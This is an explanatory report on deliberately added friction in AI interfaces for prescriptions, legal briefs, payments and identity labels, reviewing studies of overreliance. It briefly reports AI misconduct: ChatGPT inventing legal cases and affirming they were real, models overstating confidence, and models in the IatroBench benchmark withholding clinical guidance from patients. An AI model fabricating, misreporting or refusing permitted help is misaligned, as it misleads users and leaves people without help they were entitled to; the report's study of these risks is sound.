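# Deliberate friction in AI interfaces for clinical, legal, financial and identity-sensitive outputs

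## What is deliberate friction, and which outputs are high-risk?

Deliberate friction is time, effort or interruption that a designer adds on purpose between an AI output and its use, so that a person checks the output before acting on it. For example, a doctor's record-keeping software might listen to a consultation and draft a prescription with the drug, dose and frequency filled in, but not let her sign it until she retypes the dose. The software already has the dose, so the retyping isn't technically necessary. The designer added this step because a wrong dose can kill, and hopes that a doctor who has to type the number will check it more carefully than one who only has to click.

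The retyping step is an illustration, but the drafting software is on the market. In February 2026 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a tool that listens to patient visits, drafts the note and queues orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) reports that Oracle Health's agent also proposes dosages, based on the patient's history, earlier orders and the physician's saved favourites.

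Friction has to fit the error it is meant to catch, as a prescribing error that didn't involve AI shows. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the United States describes a patient at a rehabilitation facility who was prescribed 20 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly. The pharmacy's dispensing system let the pharmacist bypass a high-dose alert. The patient received the drug every day for a week and died about a week after falling ill. The prescriber and the pharmacist both face criminal charges. Requiring someone to retype the dose would not have caught the error, because 20 mg was correct and the frequency was wrong. Much of the vocabulary below describes how a friction fits an error.

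### The definition and its history

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition of friction from Amitai Etzioni. A friction is something a designer adds on purpose to make access to an AI output slower, more laborious or more mentally demanding by prompting the user to consider the task consciously. In the paper's experiment, the friction was a second button that people had to press before they saw a language model's answer to a quiz question.

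This definition is slightly too narrow to cover the prescription, because the doctor already has access to the draft and the added effort comes between reading and signing it. The definition also requires some success, since a delay during which nobody thinks would not qualify. Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, note that the field has no clear definition of friction and has not settled whether a friction must work to count as one. It seems better not to require success, because a pop-up that everybody clicks away is still a friction, and failed frictions matter as much as successful ones.

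Safety engineers had a stricter version of the idea well before AI. Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* describes "forcing functions" as constraints that force the desired behaviour. Bolton, a systems engineer at the University at Buffalo, summarises Norman's three types: an interlock makes operations happen in the proper order, a lock-in prevents people from stopping an operation too early, and a lockout keeps people away from a danger or blocks a specific error. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course gives the example of cars that require drivers to press the brake pedal before shifting out of park, a requirement that followed accidents in the 1980s in which Audis lurched during the shift. A pharmacy computer that will not fill an order until somebody enters the patient's allergies, weight and height works the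 same way.

The brake interlock works even if the driver isn't paying attention, but most of the frictions that interface designers took up later depend on the user's attention. Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, introduced the "microboundary" in this general sense, as a small obstacle before an interaction that creates a brief moment for reflection. They compare it to a credit card frozen in a block of ice, which the owner can still use but has time to reconsider using while the ice melts. Borrowing terms from psychology, they argue that the obstacle moves a person from fast, automatic thinking (System 1) to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They left to future work whether it keeps doing so after many encounters.

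Other fields have their own names for similar ideas, including "programmed inefficiencies", "seamful design" and "slow design" (Ma, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation*). The most important for AI is "cognitive forcing", a term from clinical reasoning for a step that makes people think before accepting a suggestion, such as giving their own answer first.

### Three kinds of friction, at different strengths

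In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers and sorted most of them by what changes for the user. They then built six chatbot designs of their own.

Some designs elicit a contribution by requiring the user to supply information, reasoning or action that the ordinary interface would not. The retyped dose is one example, and requiring a radiologist to record her own reading of a scan before the AI's reading appears would be another. Other designs restrict access by delaying or gating something that would otherwise be available at once. Collins and colleagues' second button is a mild case, and a bank's one-hour hold on a large transfer is a much stronger one. The remaining designs reshape the output by changing its amount, form or organisation, so that the user has to read or use it differently.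 *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers at work, tried this with deliberately semi-finished AI output that needed further human work. A legal research tool could similarly leave the holding of each case blank for the lawyer to fill in.

The sorting is rough. Four of the 73 designs fell under two headings and a few fitted none. The collection also drew heavily on social media and digital wellbeing, where the aim is often to get people to stop using something, which is not the aim when a doctor is prescribing.

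Friction also varies in strength, independently of its kind. The weakest form is a passive notice, which the user can ignore without doing anything. A soft warning interrupts the user, who can dismiss it. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass alone, or can pass only by a demanding route. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, gives the example of a phone call to a pharmacist or specialist. Retyping the dose falls between a soft warning and a hard stop, because the doctor cannot dismiss the step but needs nobody's permission to get past it.

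Readers of the medical literature should check what each study means by these words, because usage varies a good deal:

- In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any prompt to which the prescriber must respond, and a prescriber can close a soft stop without deciding anything.
- In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop demands a reason, and even a passive alert needs an acknowledgement.
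- *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the label "hard stop" on two different things, an alert that interrupts and an outright restriction.

A hospital that reports good results from a "hard stop" may therefore have tested a compulsory click or a locked door.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that stronger friction works better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt. All the studies of passive alerts in the review had positive results, but none was randomised. One of the more impressive results for a passive cue comes from *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Orders for patients whose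 photograph appeared at the top of the record had a significantly lower rate of wrong-patient errors, and the photograph took up no staff time. This was a cohort study, so patients with and without photographs may have differed in other ways.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, as when a doctor orders a drug with the wrong patient's record open. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, as when a doctor orders a harmful drug because she believes it is the correct treatment.

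Confirmation steps suit slips because they make people compare what they are doing with what they meant to do. The best test is a randomised trial by Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), reported in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, which covered 4,028 providers and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third had no check. To find errors, the researchers searched for orders that a provider withdrew and promptly placed again for a different patient. Compared with no check, the click lowered the odds of such an event by 16% and re-entry lowered them by 40%. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to a session, according to trial data quoted in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders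 in the Emergency Department*.

That is good evidence that making people produce the information works better than making them acknowledge it, at least for this slip. But the measure counts only errors that providers noticed and reversed, so it misses wrong-patient orders that nobody caught.

The same step is much less effective against a mistake. A doctor who believes that arthritis patients take methotrexate every day will type "daily" as often as the software requires. ISMP recommends a weekly default in the ordering system, which guards against accidentally selecting "daily". It also recommends a hard stop on daily orders until the prescriber enters a suitable cancer diagnosis. This can catch a false belief as well, because an arthritis patient has no such diagnosis to enter.

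AI drafting complicates the distinction, because the error may start in the draft. Suppose the doctor said "weekly" and the software wrote "daily". Her intention is right and she only has to notice the discrepancy, so this behaves like a slip. Retyping the instruction helps only if she has to produce it from her own knowledge, because if she copies it from the screen, she copies the error too. If the software instead persuades her to choose a plausible but wrong drug, her intention is now wrong, and she will approve the drug at a confirmation step.

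### The boundary

The effect of a friction also depends on where it is placed. The boundary is the point at which an output turns into an action, such as when a doctor signs an order, a lawyer files a document or a customer sends money. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes such a point for orders, which the software queues and the clinician then verifies, edits as needed and signs. A wrong draft isn't acted on until the clinician signs it, and because every queued order needs a signature, a check at that point covers all of them.

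A chatbot that only gives advice has a much weaker boundary, because the user acts outside the software. If someone asks how much of a painkiller to take, the designer can slow down their reading of the answer but can't stop them from taking the pills. Often all that remains is a passive notice. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites the line under ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to verify information.

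Designers have far more control when the system carries out the action itself. If an AI agent has access to a bank account, its payment instructions pass through software that can hold them until a person approves. If the agent is allowed to pay without asking, the instructions still pass through that software, but no person reviews them.

### Overreliance and wrongful rejection

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and wrongful rejection means rejecting or ignoring one that is right. Chen and Gero use "over-reliance" more loosely, for accepting recommendations without sufficient scrutiny. Their definition would include a doctor who signs a correct draft without reading it. That habit is also a concern, but the narrower definition is easier to measure, because a researcher with an answer key can count accepted errors, while scrutiny is hard to observe.

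Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, and it produces overreliance whenever the machine is wrong. Chen and Gero cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a language model's suggestions made expert annotators 133.5% faster. The experts also shifted their decisions toward the model's and missed several rare but important concepts.

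Most friction is meant to reduce overreliance. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that too much friction obstructs reliance that may be justified, and argues for friction proportionate to the risk of relying on each output. A doctor who dismisses an AI's correct warning about a penicillin allergy can harm the patient as much as one who accepts an AI's incorrect prescription for penicillin.

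### Four categories of output

A high-risk output is one whose errors can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Four categories contain many such outputs.

| Category | Two examples | Where the output turns into an action |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | A drafted prescription; an AI reading of a chest scan | The doctor signs the order or treats on the reading |
| Legal | A court brief with case citations; advice on a filing deadline | The lawyer files the brief; the client lets the date pass |
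| Financial | A payment instruction; a recommendation to refuse a loan | The customer releases the money; the bank sends the refusal |
| Identity-sensitive | A face match that names a suspect; a guess at a person's ethnicity from a photograph | The police make an arrest; an official enters the label in a file |

Whether an output is high-risk depends on the particular output and the action it leads to, not on its category. Epic's clinical software, for example, includes both order drafting and a text assistant that shortens or simplifies a physician's writing. A clumsy sentence is usually easy to fix, but a wrong order may not be.

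In this report, an "identity-sensitive" output is one that identifies a person or assigns them a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex, sexuality or disability. The term has no settled meaning, and could refer to checking that customers are who they claim to be, or to any text that touches on race or gender. Under the definition used here, a program's label marking a job applicant as probably disabled is identity-sensitive, but a chatbot's essay on the history of disability is not. The categories overlap. For example, a wrong-patient order is a clinical error that comes from confusing two people's identities.

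### Protective friction and sludge

Some deliberate friction obstructs people for the provider's benefit, as when a company lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them telephone during office hours to cancel. Behavioural economists call this kind of friction sludge. It is closely related to "dark patterns", which steer people into things they may not want by keeping them from stopping to think. Cox and colleagues contrast dark patterns with microboundaries, which interrupt automatic behaviour.

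The same mechanism can be protective friction or sludge. A one-day hold on a transfer can protect a customer from a fraudster, but a broker can also use one on withdrawals to avoid losing deposits. Two useful tests are who gains from the delay and whether the user's effort goes into checking anything. Chen and Gero applied something like the second test to their own prototypes. Versions with random capital letters and shaking text served nobody, and the pair dropped them because the added effort went into deciphering the words rather than judging them.

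The harder cases in professional software lie in between. For example, a lawyer may have to tick a box declaring that she has reviewed an AI draft. The box may prompt her to review it, or it may do little except shift the blame from the vendor to her, and the screen can look the same in both cases.

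## Why make an interface harder to use on purpose?

Interface designers normally try to remove steps, so a designer who adds one needs a reason. For high-risk outputs, the reason usually comes down to four premises:

1. Wrong AI outputs read as fluently as right ones.
2. People seldom check each output.
3. Some errors are irreversible once someone acts on them.
4. A pause at the boundary is the last cheap chance to catch an error.

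If all four premises are true, asking a doctor to take a few more seconds before she signs a prescription seems worthwhile. But the premises are quite different kinds of claim, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is about how outputs look to readers. A researcher could test it by showing people right and wrong outputs from the same system, without an answer key, and comparing their confidence in each. Much of the available evidence is about the models rather than their readers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models can state fabrications in the same confident prose as facts. They attribute this partly to training, because the people who rate model answers often prefer confident ones, correct or not.

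*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, shows how convincing AI errors can be. Two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, complete with plausible names, quotations and summaries. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Some errors are obvious, such as a prescription for 20 kilograms of methotrexate, but the argument for deliberate friction requires only that a fair number of serious errors look normal.

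Premise 2 needs data on how often people at work open the cited source or compare a draft with the patient's record. Ibrahim and colleagues give reasons to expect little checking, mainly that people have limited time and attention and fall back on the model's answer when a task demands too much of either. They also used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. But a database of failures can't show how often people checked and found nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence of overreliance on language models is generally lacking, which they attribute partly to poor measurement.

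There is also a reason to expect premise 2 even if users aren't lazy. Suppose a drafting tool gets one order in 200 wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes. A doctor who checks every order then spends an average of 400 minutes for each error she catches, even if she never misses one. If most of those errors are trivial, skipping the checks may be a sensible use of her time, but the serious errors harm the patient rather than her. The premise is therefore most plausible where the tool is usually right and its mistakes harm someone other than the user.

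Premise 3 depends on facts about each action, such as whether a bank can recall a transfer. Software designers already use it outside AI. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a system that makes people type "DELETE" before it erases something. Designers can first ask whether the action has to be irreversible. If the software can keep deleted files for 30 days, an undo button may protect people better than a typed confirmation, and it doesn't slow down those who meant to delete.

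Premise 4 is the weakest premise because it combines three claims. It assumes that nobody will check the output later, that a pause does little harm, and that people will use the pause to check. The first claim is often false. A pharmacist usually reviews a prescription after the doctor signs it, and opposing counsel reads a brief after the lawyer files it. The second claim fails in emergencies. La Rosa and Beretta warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that making people wait or think before they see the AI's advice can be counterproductive when time is critical.

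Adelman and colleagues' trial of wrong-patient checks somewhat supports the third claim. But those checks came well before signing, and no AI had drafted the orders, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a check works best just before signing.

### Letting friction rise with risk

Hardly anyone wants a check on every output, though the premises together might seem to justify one. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University who has written about friction for years, says in Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* that no one argues for speed bumps every five yards.

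*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* recommends "calibrated friction", which increases with epistemic risk, roughly the risk of relying on a claim without adequate grounds. When the evidence is strong, the uncertainty low and the stakes limited, the interface can present the output without interrupting the user. When the evidence is sparse, conflicting or weakly connected to the claim, or when a lot depends on the answer, the interface should prompt the user to inspect or reconsider it.

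A legal research tool could show its answer with links when every case it retrieves supports that answer. If two cases conflict, it could flag the conflict and make the lawyer open both before she can copy the answer into a brief. A simpler, related approach, selective friction, applies one fixed step to every output that meets a stated test, such as a payment to a new recipient.

The scheme depends on a good signal of risk. The paper advises against using the model's own stated confidence, the obvious candidate, because models tend to report near certainty regardless of accuracy. It instead recommends signals such as the quality of the retrieved documents, agreement between sources, and semantic uncertainty, which a system can estimate by generating several answers to one question and checking whether they mean the same thing.

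A misleading cue can do more harm than no cue. The paper uses the term "misinformed deference" for cases where people attend carefully to such a cue. Suppose a radiologist sees "97% confident" beside a wrong reading. A ten-second delay gives her more time to look at that figure. The friction has to direct her attention to something better, such as the region of the scan on which the reading depends.

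The paper gives no rule for combining the chance of an error with its severity. Both matter, since a 1% chance of a fatal dose deserves more friction than a 30% chance of a clumsy sentence. Calibrated friction also helps least with errors that have plausible-looking support, because the system treats them as safe. Users may even take the absence of a prompt as a sign that somebody has checked the output.

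A little evidence suggests that caution has to be fairly rare for users to understand it. The paper describes AVA-AI, a question-answering system used by more than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries. When its library held about 50 reports, it declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. Declining to answer is not quite the same as friction, and the system also became more useful over the same period, so rarity may not fully explain why users read refusals differently.

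### Discomfort and agency

A delay gives people time to think but no reason to use it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates waiting from engagement. One version of its writing tool unlocks AI help when the user engages with the task, and another unlocks it after a comparable wait whatever the user does. If people produced better work with the first version, waiting alone could not explain the difference.

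Interactive art gives one reason to think that effort or unease might add something to an experience. *Uncomfortable Interactions* (Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2012) argues for deliberately making some cultural experiences uncomfortable in order to entertain, enlighten or encourage social bonding. One example is *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant*, by the artists Blast Theory. Each participant walks through Venice taking phone calls that cast them as one of two real terrorists, with chances to withdraw along the way. Near the end, in a dirty alley beside a canal, a caller asks whether they could make one final commitment. Those who agree go on to a face-to-face interview about whether they would ever fight. Benford and colleagues interpret these pauses as a way of suggesting to participants that they are crossing a significant boundary.

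Something similar could apply to a prescription. A ten-second timer only delays the doctor's signature. A prompt to confirm that she means to prescribe ten times the patient's last dose is mildly unpleasant because it makes going ahead her own decision.

This is an analogy and should be given little weight. Benford and colleagues were not trying to catch errors, and their paper doesn't compare uncomfortable designs with comfortable ones. They also insist that the peak of discomfort be brief and that people have a chance to reflect afterwards. Their participants chose to take part in something they would probably do once, while a doctor may face the same message 40 times in a shift. Chen and Gero's test of whether the added effort goes into judging the answer also applies here, so discomfort is acceptable as a side effect of a good question but otherwise has no use.

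Frischmann's own case for friction is about agency. He and Susan Benesch of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023) that people need resistance to make them stop, deliberate and second-guess themselves, and that this is how they form their own beliefs and preferences. Their main example is the "I agree" button on online contracts. Reading every website's terms would waste time, so it is rational to click without reading. The click still creates a binding contract, even though the customer has not exercised the judgement that a contract is supposed to express. They suggest adding "speed bumps" at the important terms, such as a short question that tests whether the customer has understood them.

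A hospital treats a doctor's signature on an AI draft as her professional judgement. If she signs automatically, she hasn't exercised that judgement, even if the draft is correct. Protecting her agency is therefore a reason for friction even when there is no error to catch. But this benefit is much harder to measure than a reduction in errors, and a hospital could reasonably refuse to spend hours of doctors' time on it alone.

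Friction may also help people learn. *Against Frictionless AI* argues that AI removes "desirable difficulties", the struggles through which people grow. Science News' *AI can take the friction out of life* reports a similar view from researchers writing in *Communications Psychology*, who think effort often frustrates people in the moment but helps give them pleasure and purpose. This is a much stronger reason to add friction for a trainee radiologist, who needs to practise reading scans, than for a bank customer paying a bill.

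### Four objections

Some people object that friction is paternalistic because it makes competent adults prove to a machine that they have thought. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, so the objection is weaker in professional settings, where a check on a prescription protects the patient rather than the doctor. It is stronger when a customer wants to send his own money. For such cases, Benford and colleagues suggest asking whether the person, knowing afterwards what happened, would have chosen the experience. Most customers would probably accept a one-minute pause that stops a fraud, but fewer would accept a week's hold on an ordinary payment.

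Designers can also underestimate how much caution harms the people they mean to protect. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* describes IatroBench, a benchmark that gave five models the same clinical facts, sometimes in a patient's question and sometimes in a physician's. The models gave more complete guidance when the question came from a physician. In the motivating example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. Of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful, an automated judge scored 73% as causing no harm by omission. These were refusals, which go further than friction, but a hard stop that a layperson has no practical way to pass has the same effect. A designer who counts only bad advice will miss the harm caused by withholding good advice.

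The objection that friction shifts blame onto the user has more merit. A lawyer who has to tick a box on an AI draft takes on responsibility for it, but whether she can verify it depends on the rest of the design. She can check that a cited case exists with a quick search. Checking that it supports the claim takes longer, because she has to find the passage, work out whether it states the court's ruling or a passing remark, and confirm that the case is still good law. Lawyers also differ in how much time they have and which databases they can search, so the same box burdens a sole practitioner more than a large firm.

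Friction should come with evidence for each claim, time to read it, and a way to correct or reject the output. For example, the lawyer should see the cited passage beside the sentence it is meant to support. An explanation written by the AI is no substitute, because explanations do not stop people from relying too heavily on the AI. La Rosa and Beretta add that friction should match a person's role and degree of control, so a junior employee should not be asked to confirm a decision she has no authority to change. The objection still holds for a tick-box that meets none of these conditions.

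The effort spent on adding friction would often do more good if it went into a better model or an automatic check. Software can look up whether a cited case exists or compare a dose with the permitted range, and its accuracy doesn't decline with fatigue. Where a reliable automatic check exists, designers should use it instead of adding friction for users. The check must be independent of the system that made the error. When a lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm citations it had invented, it replied that the cases were real.

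Better models reduce how often a person needs to step in, but they make each intervention harder to do well. They make fewer errors, which lowers the benefit of each human check. In the earlier example, if the drafting tool erred once in 2,000 orders instead of once in 200, the doctor would need about 67 hours of checking to catch one error. That is a good argument for less friction on routine outputs. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that the errors of more capable systems are also harder to detect, because the outputs look more convincing. They expect human oversight to continue for legal and social reasons as well, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires it for high-risk systems.

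The last and most serious objection is that if the AI is more accurate than the person, forcing the person to judge can make results worse. People do override correct advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. Friction leads people to correct eight of the 20, but it also makes them suspicious enough to replace 1% of the 980 right answers with wrong ones. That creates about ten new errors, so the results are slightly worse overall. With a weaker AI that got 100 answers wrong, the same friction would fix 40 and spoil nine.

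A step that corrects eight answers and spoils ten can still be worthwhile if the eight errors would have killed someone and the ten each lead to a needless phone call. A designer can also ask people only about matters where they are more reliable than the AI. A doctor may be worse than the software at spotting drug interactions but better placed to know that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week. Asking her to confirm the current medicines uses that advantage, though asking her to choose the drug before she sees the software's suggestion may not. Neither point justifies friction in general, and a designer who can't estimate how many right answers a step will spoil doesn't yet know whether it helps.

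### Commercial pressure

A company may have good reason to leave friction out even where it would help. Users notice a ten-second delay every time, but they almost never notice the error it prevented. A rival's product without the delay feels faster and looks more capable.

*The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) argues that social media platforms frequently put efficiency first to maximise advertising revenue and engagement, often at the expense of deliberation and trust. The comparison with professional AI tools is loose because they mostly earn money in other ways, and it doesn't show how many users would leave over an extra step. Still, some users took AVA-AI's refusals for incompetence, which suggests that caution can damage a product's reputation. Raters who prefer confident answers create a similar pressure against caution during training.

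Frischmann and Benesch doubt that more competition would fix this, because even a perfectly competitive market would leave externalities, or harms to people outside the transaction. For example, a patient harmed by a bad draft usually had no say in which software the hospital bought.

Voluntary friction is therefore most likely where the party that pays for errors also controls the design. A bank that must refund defrauded customers has a direct interest in slowing suspicious transfers. A hospital that fears lawsuits can require its supplier to build in checks, even if its doctors would rather not have them. A consumer chatbot company has much less reason to interrupt someone who asks about a drug dose, since it bears little of the harm and may lose the user. Such companies will tend to choose a disclaimer or tick-box, which protects them cheaply, over friction that takes up the user's time.

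A rule requiring every competitor to add the same step would remove the disadvantage of going first. In the United States, such a rule could face a First Amendment challenge. Frischmann and Benesch argue that courts should treat many friction rules like limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on megaphones at night. If the rule is neutral about content, courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the strict scrutiny they apply to many rules about what people may say. On that reasoning, a required pause before every transfer above a fixed sum would be easier to defend than a required pause whenever an AI's answer looks doubtful, although the second is closer to calibrated friction.

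## Which kinds of friction help people catch AI errors?

Friction only helps if people use it to check the output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether they do. It analysed answers from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to lower the carbohydrate in each by swapping one ingredient. They picked one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then one of about ten replacements, aiming for one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A person guessing at random would remove the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

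Buçinca and colleagues scripted a simulated AI to suggest ingredient swaps for pictured meals. It chose the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the other 25%, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing one that contained little. People could catch these errors by looking at the picture, because one ingredient in each meal had far more carbohydrate than the rest.

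Each participant worked with two designs and did 12 scored meals with each, three of which came with wrong advice. One design had no AI. In two others, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each swap. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three more designs added friction:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it, much like the second button in the experiment by Collins and colleagues.
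- The participant made the whole decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds, behind a message that the AI was processing the image, and then saw the suggestion.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
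| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, meals where the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations removed the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Friction raised this to 27%, a large and statistically significant improvement that still recovered less than half of the loss. It also made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong choice of ingredient. The results were weaker for the whole swap. Friction tripled the share of right answers, but the share of people following the AI's whole wrong swap fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

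The three frictions did not differ significantly from one another. So the experiment supports friction in general, at least for this task, but doesn't show whether answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds. A larger experiment might have found a difference.

### Why people caught more errors but scored no better

Across all 12 meals, people removed the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% of the time with friction. These totals are close partly because the AI was wrong for only a quarter of the meals, so an improvement of 19 percentage points on those meals adds less than 5 points to the total. The standard errors on the totals, which measure random variation, are about 2 points each, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small.

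With friction, people probably also did slightly worse when the AI was right. The 56% total with explanations implies that people removed the right ingredient from about 72% of the meals with right advice. The same calculation gives about 67% with friction. Over 12 meals, friction therefore gained a little over half a right answer on the three with wrong advice and lost a little under half on the other nine. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the five-point drop could be chance, but the scores for the whole swap imply a drop of about the same size.

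As in the example of 1,000 AI answers, the net effect of friction depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way regardless of the AI's error rate, friction would raise the total by about 7 points with an AI that was wrong half the time and lower it by about 4 points with an AI that was wrong on one meal in 20. People would presumably adjust to a better or worse AI, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

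Both groups also did worse than the AI alone. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time.

### Who benefits, and who minds

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions. The average ratings are less clear. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with explanations and 3.72 with friction, while willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants rated the designs with friction as more complex but didn't find the task harder.

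The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlations between ratings and scores. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on the meals where the AI's advice was wrong. The less pleasant designs may have made people perform better, or trusting people may follow wrong advice more often whatever the design. If the second explanation is right, friction doesn't have to be unpopular to work.

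There is also some evidence that friction helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by their scores on four questions about "need for cognition", which is roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of whole swaps that the high-scoring half got right from 2% to 11%. The low-scoring half's share went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

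There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. On the easier measure, choosing the ingredient to remove, both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers). The comparison also relies on a separate test within each half, which can't show that the effect differed between them. High scorers, who seemed to gain most from the designs with friction, trusted and liked them significantly less than the ones with explanations, while low scorers' ratings barely differed.

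Other experiments have had similar results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Communications of the ACM also reports that a larger experiment by researchers at Beijing Normal University, on scepticism about ChatGPT's answers, found a similar effect. The psychiatric result matters most here because the same general approach failed on a far more serious question than one about carbohydrate.

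Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people who are less inclined to think hard, since those people didn't object to the friction. Hospitals seem unlikely to give doctors a personality questionnaire to decide how many confirmations each one gets. A more practical response is to make checking so easy that it doesn't require much inclination to think hard.

### Answering first, with physicians

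People who see an AI's suggestion first tend to reason from it. Asking them to answer before they see it gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the person knows to look again.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order of human and AI input in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one workflow, physicians could use the AI from the start. In the other, they answered alone, pasted the case and their answer into the AI, read its analysis and then revised or kept their answer. Each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which workflow a physician had used scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

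Physicians did no better when they answered before consulting the AI. They scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when they started with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most affect a patient, those who started with the AI scored 8.9% higher, a significant difference. Physicians averaged 75% without the AI, lower than with either workflow.

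The trial leaves open whether answering first helps physicians catch AI errors. Everett and colleagues planted no wrong advice and scored the quality of the answers, so their results don't separate marks lost by accepting AI errors from marks lost for other reasons. The AI alone scored higher than unaided physicians (the paper gives the AI's score as both 87% and 90%), so a physician usually gained by moving towards its answer.

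Physicians who answered first were still willing to revise their answers. Of the 43 in that group, 14 never wrote anything to the AI beyond the required input, and all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis. Across the group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the AI's view.

In this workflow, the AI received the physician's answer along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently first, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. A physician with the wrong diagnosis may therefore have received a second opinion biased towards it. To get two independent opinions, the software has to withhold the person's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

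### Giving people something to check

People who answer first can tell that they disagree with the AI, but not where it went wrong. An explanation might show them, if it is easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people in total found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. This may be why the explanations in the meal experiment helped so little. They listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so a careful person could notice that, say, the rice was missing from the list. But the figures beside the ingredients described the replacements, while the AI's error was failing to recognise something on the plate.

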